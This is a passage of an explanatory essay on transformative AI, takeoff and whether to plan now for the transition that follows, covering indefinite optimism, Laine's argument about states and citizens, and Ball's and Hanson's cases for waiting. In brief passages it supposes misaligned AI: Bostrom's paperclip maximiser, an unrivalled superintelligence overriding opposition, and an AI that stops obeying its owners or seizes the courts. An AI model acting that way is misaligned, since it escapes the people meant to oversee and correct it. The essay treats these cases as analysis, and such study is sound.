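# Whether to Plan Now for the Transition After Transformative AI

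## Transformative AI, takeoff and the transition period

Many AI researchers and forecasters expect artificial intelligence to change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and some expect this within a few years. They disagree about whether to plan now for the years that follow, when governments, companies and citizens would settle who holds power, who owns what and which rules apply. Some see little use in planning this early, while others think much of what happens in those years will depend on laws, agreements and institutions that people have to start building beforehand.

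### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then making the risks of AI a priority. It concerns AI's effect on the world, so a system can qualify without resembling a human mind. Karnofsky's example is a system that can read the scientific literature, form new hypotheses and design experiments to test them. Such a system might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while remaining poor at most other things people do. Readers kept underestimating how large a change the term implies, confusing it with the "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and power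 across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) explains the idea partly through examples that don't meet this definition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. The scientific community can do a great deal that no single person can, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that an AI would qualify if, given its own laboratories and factories, it could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year.

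People use the word "aligned" in two senses. An AI is aligned in the narrower sense if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, and in the wider sense if it reliably pursues what is good for people. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It is misaligned in both senses, since its programmers did not want this outcome either. An AI can be aligned in only the narrower sense if the people directing it have bad aims. One bad outcome Alexander considers is an AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, which would do exactly what its developers intend while everyone else suffers.

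Takeoff is the stretch from AI that can do most of the work of AI research to superintelligence. It deserves a name of its own because AI research is itself a job that AI can do: better systems do better research, which yields better systems again. If each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, progress runs away. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them, it slows down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, breaks the path into milestones:

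- an automated coder, which could replace a laboratory's entire programming staff;
- a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results;
- superintelligence, which the group pins down with a ratio. The gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

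The same group's scenario *AI 2027* is a concrete example of a takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes it as going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

By late 2026, AI development had come close to the start of takeoff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded in November that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. But *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, reported that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants.

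The transition period runs from the start of takeoff until a lasting political and economic order has formed. The 1940s give a rough idea of what forming such an order involves. In the seven years between the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 and the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, governments founded the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union. Most of those bodies still exist. A transition period after transformative AI would raise similar questions, along with new ones, such as whether an AI system can own property.

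None of these terms has a precise boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the arrival of human-level AI to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot tell exactly when they entered it. The word "cloud" is of little help to them while the mist is thickening, but it is a great help before the climb, when they are deciding whether to bring a rope.

### Four quantities that people confuse

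Many arguments about the future of AI depend on the word "timelines", which people use to mean different things. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists half a dozen meanings, including the time until an AI has some particular ability, the time until some effect in the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Anyone deciding whether to plan needs to distinguish four quantities, one of which is not a length of time.

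Forecasters argue most about how soon takeoff will begin. After METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define that milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without any AI. On the definition used here, takeoff would already be under way by then. Earlier in 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred. The two forecasts concern somewhat different thresholds, which explains part of the gap between them, though surely not all of it.

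Takeoff duration is how long a takeoff lasts in calendar time. Published guesses run from months to decades. The start date does not determine the duration, since a takeoff that begins next year could be slowed by a shortage of chips, and one that begins in 2050 could finish within months.

A takeoff may also be decisive, leaving one AI system or one group able to impose its will on everyone else. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be "unrivalled", able to defeat any attempt to block its main goal. Alternatively, several companies or states could end up with comparable systems and still have to bargain with one another. Decisiveness is separate from alignment, since the one group in control might be a government whose AI obeys it perfectly.

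The last quantity is how long the new technology takes to spread through the economy. Alexander calls this the diffusion gap and measures it from the day AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to the day it actually does half of them. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, because companies first had to hire technicians and buy specialist software. AI might spread faster because it can do much of its own installation, or slower because of regulation. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that the gap will be under ten years and a 25 per cent chance that it will be under three. On those estimates, the technology may well still be spreading when far more capable systems already exist in the laboratory.

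Two invented cases show how far the four can come apart.

In one scenario, takeoff begins in 2041 and lasts five months. Three American companies and two Chinese ones go through it within weeks of each other, since they train similar systems on similar chips, and none of the five ends up able to overpower the rest. Outside the laboratories, little changes at first. Hospitals wait for licences, courts reject documents that no human lawyer has signed, and factories need machinery that nobody has built yet. In 2055, people still do more than half of all office work. Takeoff ends before most parliaments have debated it, but the transition period goes on for decades because the five companies, their governments and everybody else still have to reach an agreement.

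In the other case, takeoff begins in 2028 and takes ten years because chip shortages and slow experiments hold it back at every stage. AI spreads through the economy almost as fast as it improves, and by 2033 most firms depend on it. One state has slightly better systems than its rivals. It uses them to secure a slightly larger share of the world's chips, which lets it build better systems still, and the cycle repeats every year. Nothing that happens looks like a seizure of power. By 2038 no coalition can refuse that state anything, and the transition period ends almost as soon as the takeoff does, because the order the state dictates lasts.

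Neither case is a forecast, and in practice the quantities may well move together. A rival six months behind the leader has no time to catch up if the whole takeoff lasts five months, but is barely behind if it lasts ten years. This is a reason to expect short takeoffs to be decisive more often than long ones. But that is an empirical claim that needs evidence, because "fast" does not mean "decisive", and people easily infer one from the other without noticing.

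### Where the question came from

The idea that a sufficiently capable machine would relieve people of their remaining problems is about sixty years old. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A few years earlier, Good (1962) thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, in the hands of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would reason better than people about policy and even ethics, so people could hand many investigations and decisions over to it, and the most important choice would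 be its top goal.

In 2025, it was still common among people who expected superintelligence to think that alignment settles everything. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if developers fail at alignment, and the aligned AI handles any remaining problems if they succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against this view. Since then, more of the field's effort has gone into asking what else needs preparing, and the scenarios people write reflect this change. The AI Futures Project first depicted runaway AI development in 2027, then published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The group explicitly presents the later scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

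### The dispute

The question is whether anyone should work now on arrangements for the transition period, in addition to aligning AI. One such arrangement could be a treaty on who may run the largest data centres, or a law that stops a government from replacing its soldiers with machines that answer to one person. Both sides accept that transformative AI is coming, but they disagree about whether working on these arrangements before takeoff will make any difference after it.

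People who would postpone planning for the transition give four reasons. The reasons rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest. For example, someone who expects a catastrophe doesn't trust that the outcome will be good, but may still believe that the takeoff will be too short for any plan to matter.

- Trust in good outcomes: the future will turn out well, as it mostly has so far, without anybody having to know how (the investor Peter Thiel's name for this attitude is indefinite optimism).
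- Waiting to learn more: nobody can yet see what the problems of the transition period will look like, and plans made once they are in view will be better than plans made now.
- Leaving the work to AI: aligned superintelligence will solve the remaining problems better than people can, so people should deliberately leave the problems for it, a policy that goes by the name of deferral.
- A takeoff too short to plan for: events will move so fast, and leave one party so completely in charge, that no arrangement made beforehand will survive them.

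## Indefinite optimism and what separates it from other kinds of hope

The term "indefinite optimism" comes from a course on start-up companies that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, taught at Stanford University in 2012. Blake Masters, a student, published class notes as *Peter Thiel's CS183*, which he and Thiel later turned into the book *Zero to One* (2014). Thiel used the term to describe how Americans save, invest and build. He barely mentioned AI, though he listed machine learning among the things start-ups use as an excuse for not thinking about the future.

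### Thiel's division

Thiel sorted people by whether they expect the future to be better or worse than the present, and by whether they think people can know and control it or chance decides it. He placed whole countries in the resulting table. The book calls the view that people can know and control the future "definite", while the notes mostly call it "determinate".

| | Things will get better | Things will get worse |
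|---|---|---|
| Definite | People plan large projects and carry them out: the United States until the 1960s | People know what is coming and prepare for it: China |
| Indefinite | People expect progress, can't say what it will consist of, and keep their options open: the United States from 1982 to 2007 | People expect decline and have no idea what to do: Japan since the 1990s, Europe |

Definite optimists typically go into engineering, while indefinite optimists go into law and finance, where people follow a procedure and trust that something good will come of it.

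Thiel doubted that indefinite optimism could last because it discourages both saving and investment. People who expect to be richer later have little reason to save, and Americans were saving about 4 per cent of their income, against nearly 40 per cent in China. People who don't know what to build have little reason to invest, and American companies were generating about a trillion dollars in cash a year and hoarding it. Each habit makes sense by itself, but together they leave a country counting on what Thiel called "a future that no one is working toward".

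The charge of indefinite optimism is much stronger against a whole society than against one person. Someone can sensibly expect better cancer drugs in twenty years without being able to name a compound, because thousands of chemists are working on such drugs. The belief becomes incoherent when everyone holds it, or when nobody is working on the particular thing hoped for. So before applying the charge to the transition after transformative AI, one has to ask who is working on which parts of it.

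Thiel also conflates knowing the future with controlling it. Astronomers can predict every eclipse this century but can't change any of them. A fire brigade can't predict which house will burn next, but it can put the fire out because someone bought the engine and trained the crew beforehand. Much of the planning people propose for the transition is similar preparation for events they can't predict, so not knowing what is coming doesn't by itself make a person indefinite.

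Definite plans can also be bad ones. A review of *Zero to One* on the forum LessWrong points to many failed megaprojects, and suggests that societies became less confident because so many plans went wrong. One of Thiel's own examples is a bad definite plan. In the 1940s John Reber, a schoolteacher, proposed to dam San Francisco Bay in two places, fill in some 20,000 acres and build a 32-lane highway. Congress held hearings, and it turned out that the new freshwater lakes would evaporate too quickly.

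### Attitudes that resemble it

Indefinite optimists expect the future to get better but have no idea how it will and no plan to make it so. Several other attitudes are superficially similar, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to apply them all to one problem. Suppose AI does nearly all the work that people now do for pay, and most households can no longer live on what they earn.

An indefinite optimist thinks people will manage because they always have, but can't say what people will live on. A definite optimist has a plan, such as a public fund that buys shares in AI companies now and pays every citizen a dividend later, and can point to people carrying it out. Others can then examine the plan and find out whether it is a poor one.

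Someone who favours deferral has also chosen to let an aligned superintelligence work out how households will get an income. Others can dispute that choice, for instance by asking whether the people in power will take the AI's advice.

Keeping options open means sacrificing something now to postpone a decision. A government might gather data on lost jobs and stop any company from gaining a position that later laws couldn't undo. Thiel treats this habit as a symptom of an indefinite outlook and compares it to a student joining every club to fill out a résumé. His criticism is fair to the student, but not to someone who can name the options that are about to disappear and say what they would give up to keep them. It also doesn't apply to people who have principled reasons for waiting until the problems are visible.

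Trust in decentralised adaptation is the kind of hope hardest to separate from indefinite optimism, and many people whom critics accuse of indefinite optimism would probably say they hold this trust instead. People with this trust can't say what households will live on either, but they can say how an answer will be found: firms, charities, towns and voters will try many approaches, prices and elections will show which ones work, and others will copy those. This mechanism depends on people having money, because prices don't respond to those without it, and on governments holding elections that can restrain them. Evidence that these conditions will fail could therefore change the minds of people who trust the mechanism, whereas indefinite optimists can't say what would change theirs because their expectation doesn't rest on a mechanism.

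### Three statements

Hardly anyone calls themselves an indefinite optimist, so the label is only useful if it fits things that people have actually written.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is quite definite about machines but far vaguer about society. He predicts agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that find novel insights probably in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027. He also describes self-reinforcing growth, in which robots mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. He writes that whole classes of jobs will go, but that people can adapt to almost anything, and that the world will be getting rich so quickly that it can "seriously entertain new policy ideas", though he doesn't name any. He thinks a new social contract will probably come through gradual changes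 that add up to something big.

Altman's view of jobs and the social contract fits the definition of indefinite optimism almost exactly. He says somewhat more about who gets to use superintelligence. He wants developers first to solve alignment, in the wider sense of getting AI to act on "what we collectively really want", and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He trusts society, which he calls resilient and quick to adapt, to work out the rest. This trust in decentralised adaptation depends on nobody concentrating the technology, but he doesn't say who would enforce that condition.

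Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), summed up Altman's plan for after alignment as muddling through, and objected that people can't adapt to everything, since some events kill them. But when the journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would say which policies he had in mind, Mowshowitz defended the omission. He replied that the world isn't rich enough for those policies yet, that anybody who names them now invites attack before anyone has to choose, and that people can settle the matter later with superintelligent help. If that was Altman's reasoning, his silence was partly tactical and partly deferral, though we can't tell from his text how much each mattered. He also had a commercial interest. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid growth, called him "hardly a disinterested observer".

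His company has since become more specific. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) starts from the view that incremental policy changes won't be enough, and calls its ideas early and exploratory. According to The Next Web (2026), they include taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour working week and a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies. OpenAI therefore has ideas, but they are proposals rather than a plan in progress.

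In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that many of AI's benefits seemed inevitable because market forces drive them, whereas the risks depend on what people do. He expected comparative advantage to keep people useful at work for a time, since even if AI is better at everything, it is efficient to leave people the tasks at which they lag least. Eventually, he thought, AI would become so cheap and capable that the present economic system would stop making sense. He drew comfort from earlier transitions, from foraging to farming and from feudalism to industry, and mentioned a large universal basic income as one possible part of an answer. He lacked a plan, but he didn't assume that things would work out without one, because he thought people would probably have to fight for a good outcome. Without that last point, the passage would be a clear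 case of indefinite optimism.

By January 2026, Amodei no longer found the history comforting. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that workers recovered from earlier shocks because each new machine covered only a small part of what people can do. He would bet "pretty strongly" against a similar recovery with AI, which improves faster, covers most mental work at once, and will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He described his remedies as ways to buy time and openly deferred the restructuring of markets, hoping that people could use AI to do it by the time AI can do everything.

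Then in June, Amodei conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly pushed for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and data on lost jobs, and that it was time to go further. He now wanted wage insurance (which makes up part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job), tax breaks for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) describes his call that autumn to slow the frontier until safety work can keep up, which Altman endorsed. By 30 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he was asking Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any new frontier model may help build the next. Anthropic had already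 delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei in late 2026 is therefore a definite optimist about pace, at least in intention, since most of the plan still needs legislation. He has a list of stopgaps for the economy that follows and, beyond them, the hope that AI will help.

The purest example of indefinite optimism comes second-hand, from *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. It reports a conversation with a well-connected person in the AI world who agreed that AI would most likely displace human workers, and believed that the result would "default to utopia", where people wouldn't need jobs and would write poetry. This person had a vivid picture of the future but no route to it, and the missing route is what makes the optimism indefinite. Drago and Laine reply that this is faith that somebody else will figure it out, and that the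 somebody else is no better informed. One anonymous remark, reported by people who disagree with it, is poor evidence of how common the view is.

Laine had described much the same future a year before, in an essay on the benefits of AI signed Rudolf and Florence. The essay describes a world of plenty in which everybody has time for art and friendship, with the Burning Man festival among its models. But its optimism is conditional on people being able to control their AI systems and give the resulting society good incentives.

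### The best defence

Two hundred and fifty years ago, about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Today only a few per cent do, and no government ministry planned what the others would do instead. Machines first made farm workers more productive, then took over parts of the job, then nearly all of it. People moved into factories and later offices, doing work that nobody in 1776 could have described. Muehlhauser's charts of human well-being show the result. Rudolf and Florence compare 142 countries and find that income per head correlates strongly with life satisfaction (0.79, with income on a logarithmic scale).

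A defender of indefinite optimism can point to its past success, and can also argue that the knowledge needed to improve life is scattered among millions of people and that much of it doesn't exist until somebody tries something. A planner in 1800 who set out to provide for the displaced farm workers of 1900 would have planned for the wrong trades. This also answers Thiel, since nearly everybody was working on some small part of the twentieth century even though nobody was working toward the whole.

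Thiel granted that evolution produces astonishing things without a plan, but pointed out that it takes billions of years and that the participants often have a terrible time. He offered cities as a counterexample. São Paulo grew without much of a design, and the five-mile drive between the airport and the centre can take three hours. Industrialisation also brought decades in which British output per worker grew while wages lagged far behind, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Conditions later improved partly because people had campaigned for specific reforms, such as limits on child labour, public schools and the vote. Wealth made those reforms affordable, but people still had to draft them. In 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, cited US aid for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement as a model for the AI era. Fortune (2026) reports that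 he then admitted the aid hadn't worked, because the benefits were too hard to get.

So the historical record is a reason to trust decentralised adaptation over a long enough period, with deliberate reforms along the way, but not to expect improvement whatever the circumstances.

### Why states looked after people

Laine doesn't dispute that life improved without a master plan, but his reply focuses on the circumstances. He asks why governments let so much of the gains reach ordinary people when they could have kept them for a small elite, and he finds three reasons. The Enlightenment changed what people thought they owed one another. Growing wealth made it possible to help the poor without going bankrupt. And industrial states had a selfish motive, because a country needed educated workers, prosperous customers and free scientists to compete with its rivals. Feudal rulers had no such motive,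 because they got ahead by extracting wealth from peasants and spending it on war.

AI may remove a state's selfish motive for treating its citizens well. If machines do the work, teach the recruits and fight the wars, a state gains no strength by spending money on its citizens, and a rival that spends the money on more machines pulls ahead. Citizens also lose leverage. A government has to listen when dockworkers strike or soldiers refuse an order, but it has less reason to listen to people whose work it no longer needs. AI would make generosity cheaper, and it could improve or worsen moral attitudes, but good treatment would then depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power. Rudolf and Florence called it luck that industrialisation tied national power to a large and educated middle class. Amodei similarly thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population.

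Laine also expects inequality to freeze. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he reasons that nobody will be able to rise by working or founding a company once AI does both, and that everyone will earn the same return on savings because they will have equally good AI advisers. People then keep whatever rank they held when the change came, however fast the economy grows.

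Critics have mostly attacked the premise that human labour will lose its value. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind names three limits on automation: people keep tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, customers prefer a human for some services, and certain decisions seem to require human moral judgement. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will keep finding profitable ways to fit in with automated production. A commenter there points out that comparative advantage guarantees people something to do, but not enough pay to cover food. Amodei adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person could cost more than the person's work is worth.

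But Laine's argument depends on whether the state needs people, not on whether they have jobs. Even if half a country's people worked as musicians, waiters and yoga teachers, its government could withstand a strike by all of them. Of Susskind's three limits, the moral one would protect people best, because if the law says that only a human may sentence a prisoner or give the order to shoot, the people in those posts can still refuse.

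A better objection is that institutions can go on protecting people after the economic reason for doing so has weakened. Pensioners produce little for the market and can't usefully go on strike, yet they do well in many countries, largely because they vote. Laine accepts some of this. His best case resembles Norway, where oil money pays for general comfort, but is richer, more unequal and more static. He thinks democracy is the strongest thing in people's favour, though he notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Mowshowitz, who shares many of his worries, guesses that a very rich elite would treat everyone else rather well even if nothing forced it to.

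The Norwegian case, however, counts against leaving things alone. Norway was a settled democracy with strong unions and a working tax system before it found oil, so the oil money flowed into existing arrangements. Countries that found oil first and hoped for good institutions afterwards have often fared much worse. Laine has given a reason why the last two centuries can't, on their own, stand as evidence that people will do well after AI, though he hasn't shown that they will do badly. Anybody who relies on that record now has to say what will replace the missing incentive.

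### A wide target or a narrow one

Indefinite optimism would be easier to defend if almost any path led to a good future. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether this is so. Many people would say that a world where everyone is rich, free, healthy and at peace has already achieved most of what matters, whatever else is true of it. On that view, many different futures would be good, and a society may well reach one of them without planning.

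MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is a narrow target. The leading citizens of many past societies thought their society was decent even though it kept slaves. A rich and peaceful future could contain a wrong on the same scale, for example if it relied on billions of conscious digital minds and treated them as equipment. It might also fall far short of what was possible, through poor use of the resources beyond Earth or a mistaken view of what makes a life go well.

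Their reasoning depends on how the separate parts of a good future combine. A society might get each of five parts 80 per cent right. If the parts add up, so that a failure in one leaves the others intact, the society gets 80 per cent of the possible value. If they multiply, so that a failure in one spoils the rest, it gets 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With ten parts, it gets about 11 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the multiplying model is closer to the truth.

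The history of moral blindness is a hard objection to answer for anyone who thinks the target is wide, since people inside a flawed society are badly placed to notice its flaws. The argument for a narrow target multiplies the parts as if they were independent, but a society honest enough to correct one grave mistake is probably more likely to correct the next. The width of the target also depends on one's moral view. Someone who thinks that little more is at stake once every person is safe and free will find the target wide, and has no obvious reason to care about the unused resources of distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views of this kind and conclude that most plausible ones still make a nearly ideal future hard to reach.

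Even if they are right, an indefinite optimist need not be troubled, because indefinite optimism expects only that the future will be better than the present. A world could be far better than today's while reaching a small fraction of what was possible. Laine's argument is a greater threat to that modest hope, because it gives a reason to fear that most people could end up worse off, or at least powerless. If the target is narrow, a detailed plan drawn up in 2026 would very likely miss it too. That favours arrangements that let people notice mistakes and change course. MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a state of society from which many good futures are still within reach, is based on this reasoning.

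## The case for waiting until the problems are visible

Anyone who doubts that a plan made in 2026 could hit a narrow target may prefer to make the plan later. Many people who argue for waiting expect serious problems, but they think that nobody can yet describe those problems well enough to solve them, and that a wrong plan can do more harm than no plan.

### Dean Ball's reasons

In September 2025 Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that most proposals for regulating AI were premature. Yet he compares the adjustment ahead to writing a new constitution, and puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

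Part of his case is about government in general. He says that in a democracy the government reacts to the public's impulses, and he thinks it should. He also learned in the White House how hard it is to get ahead of events. But voters can want their government to prepare for something, so this part of his case is weak without the rest.

Ball also thinks nobody knows what form the technology will take. Today's models can't easily learn new skills on the job, as people can. Developers might get round this by giving a model an enormous working memory, which would barely change how governments need to oversee it. Or they might enable the model to rewrite itself as it learns. The system in use would then differ from the one inspectors had tested, and Ball thinks the rules would have to be quite different too. The economics are just as unclear, since AI companies could end up like water utilities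 or like Standard Oil.

AI may also change government. Ball sees little point in spending years extending ageing agencies to cover a technology that may soon make better kinds of agency possible.

He also holds public policy to a higher standard than his own decisions. He will bet on his forecasts in financial markets, but he won't recommend a law when he is only 60 or 70 per cent confident, because a law affects millions of people.

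These reasons matter more because early rules are hard to undo. Ball worries about AI companies growing so large that nobody can stand up to them. He suspects that models anyone can download and run may help prevent this, though he admits they could also turn out to be terrible. A law meant to stop misuse could eliminate these models and entrench the companies. Ball also expects interest groups to take over any central regulator, so an office that legislators create to prevent engineered pandemics could end up protecting teachers' jobs.

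Ball makes exceptions for threats that people already understand. Quantum computers could break the encryption that banks and governments use, so the American government has set standards for replacements, and Apple's iMessage already uses one. He wants similar early work on defences against biological and cyber attacks. In his summary, Wiblin, who conducted the interview, adds transparency rules and whistleblower protection because they help in almost any future.

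Ball has changed his mind in response to new evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball saw how quickly such models would improve. The next year he supported a milder bill, SB 53. He points out that no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented happened in the meantime. The delay seems to have done little harm, though one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters.

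Wiblin replied that things will never settle enough for a perfect moment to arrive, and that governments could pass rules early and improve them each year, as a software company does with its products. He also compared Ball to a doctor who recommends one treatment but would choose another for himself. Ball answered that he distrusts his own intuitions, and that acting on them would probably do more harm than good.

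### Hanson's conditions

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the history of technology. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes a future in which people can deal with most problems as they appear. It has several features:

- Many competing firms sell AI of similar ability at similar prices.
- The technology improves gradually, and no faster than customers can put it to use.
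- Competition limits the damage. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.
- Owners carry liability insurance for harm to bystanders, as motorists do.

Hanson adds that people have usually learned to control a system by studying in detail how it does concrete tasks, which they can't do before the system exists. He grants that an AI running a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but compares this to a coup by human managers, which he says societies already know how to handle. This is the weakest part of his case, because liability only works while a court can make somebody pay, so it offers no protection against an AI or a group that has taken over the courts.

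He also argues that money invested now will pay for more research later. At a real return of 5 per cent, a million dollars grows to about 130 million in a century, but to only 1.1 million in two years, so the argument is stronger the further away the problem is. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off. He compared early work on its risks to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that the public would stop listening if experts raised the alarm too early. His comparison made sense if AI was a century away, but it makes much less sense now that serious forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

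Hanson accepts that early work would be justified if AI arrived suddenly, in one place, and no one could influence it afterward. People would have to act beforehand, and since they couldn't know the date, they would have to start at once. Even if the average wait were two hundred years, he says, the chance in any given year would be half a per cent, which is high enough to justify doing something. But he thinks this scenario is unlikely, because innovation mostly consists of many small steps. The best locomotives, for instance, improved fairly smoothly over time. However, people made those improvements, whereas takeoff begins when AI can do most of the research, so the history of locomotives is better evidence about the years before takeoff than about takeoff itself.

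Ball's position rests on a similar expectation. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he argues that intelligence can't replace knowledge that people get only by experiment. If a dry planet were about to gain an atmosphere and rain, he thinks no mind, however clever, could work out exactly where its rivers would run in fifty years any faster than the rain would show it. He concludes that an AI couldn't take over the world overnight. But he writes that he would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering in an instant. So Ball and Hanson would both stop favoring waiting if they came to expect a sudden enough takeoff.

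### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still steer a technology early on, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

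His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Now the harms are well known, but cars are hard to change because whole cities depend on them.

The Collingridge dilemma is as much a reason against waiting as for it, because those who wait avoid acting in ignorance but then face a technology they can no longer change. Collingridge himself wanted decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and fixed at little cost. He also advised keeping several technical options available, though he admitted that this flexibility is expensive.

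Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that choosing a correctable path takes the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. Nobody in 1908 could estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution from petrol cars, because nobody had imagined that pollution. Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so people need some idea of which options will be worth having. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, but its effects were far easier to predict than the petrol car's were in 1908. AI in 2026 is somewhere between the two, because millions of people have used it at work for years but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

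### When waiting pays

Suppose AI will take one of two equally likely forms, and each needs a different rule. The right rule has a value of 10 and the wrong one has a value of −6. A government that picks a rule now has an even chance of being right, so the expected value of picking now is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

A government that waits will see which form has arrived and choose the right rule, provided there is still time to act. If p is the chance that there is still time, waiting is worth 10p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above 20 per cent.

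A government could be quite pessimistic about its chances of acting in time and still do better by waiting. But this result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 10p | 20% |
| The wrong rule costs 12 | −1 | 10p | 0% |
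| The government is 65% sure which form is coming | 4.4 | 10p | 44% |
| Running out of time costs 6 | 2 | 16p − 6 | 50% |
| The government can replace a wrong early rule | 2 + 6.5p | 10p | 57% |

Ball's fear of locking in a bad arrangement corresponds to the case where the wrong rule causes a loss of 12. In that case, acting now does harm on average, so even a slim chance of acting later is better. His demand for more than 60 or 70 per cent confidence is harder to defend as a general rule. At 65 per cent confidence, acting now is better if the chance of acting in time later is below 44 per cent.

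The original example also assumes that having no rule is harmless. If having no rule did as much damage as having the wrong one, waiting would be better only if the government were more likely than not to act in time.

The most important assumption is that nobody can revise an early rule. Suppose instead that the government can replace a wrong rule whenever it would have had time to make a new one, and that the false start reduces the payoff by 3. A wrong first guess is then worth 7 with probability p, and −6 otherwise. Since the first guess has an even chance of being right, acting now is worth 2 + 6.5p on average, and waiting is better only if p is above 57 per cent. If the government can replace a wrong rule only half as often as it could have made a new one, the threshold drops to about 30 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard laws are to change.

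Rules are often very hard to change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, updating the threshold would have taken another bill. An earlier draft had let a regulator update the definition. Legislators probably gave up this flexibility for a political reason, to reassure start-ups with a fixed sum.

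### How far people can see ahead

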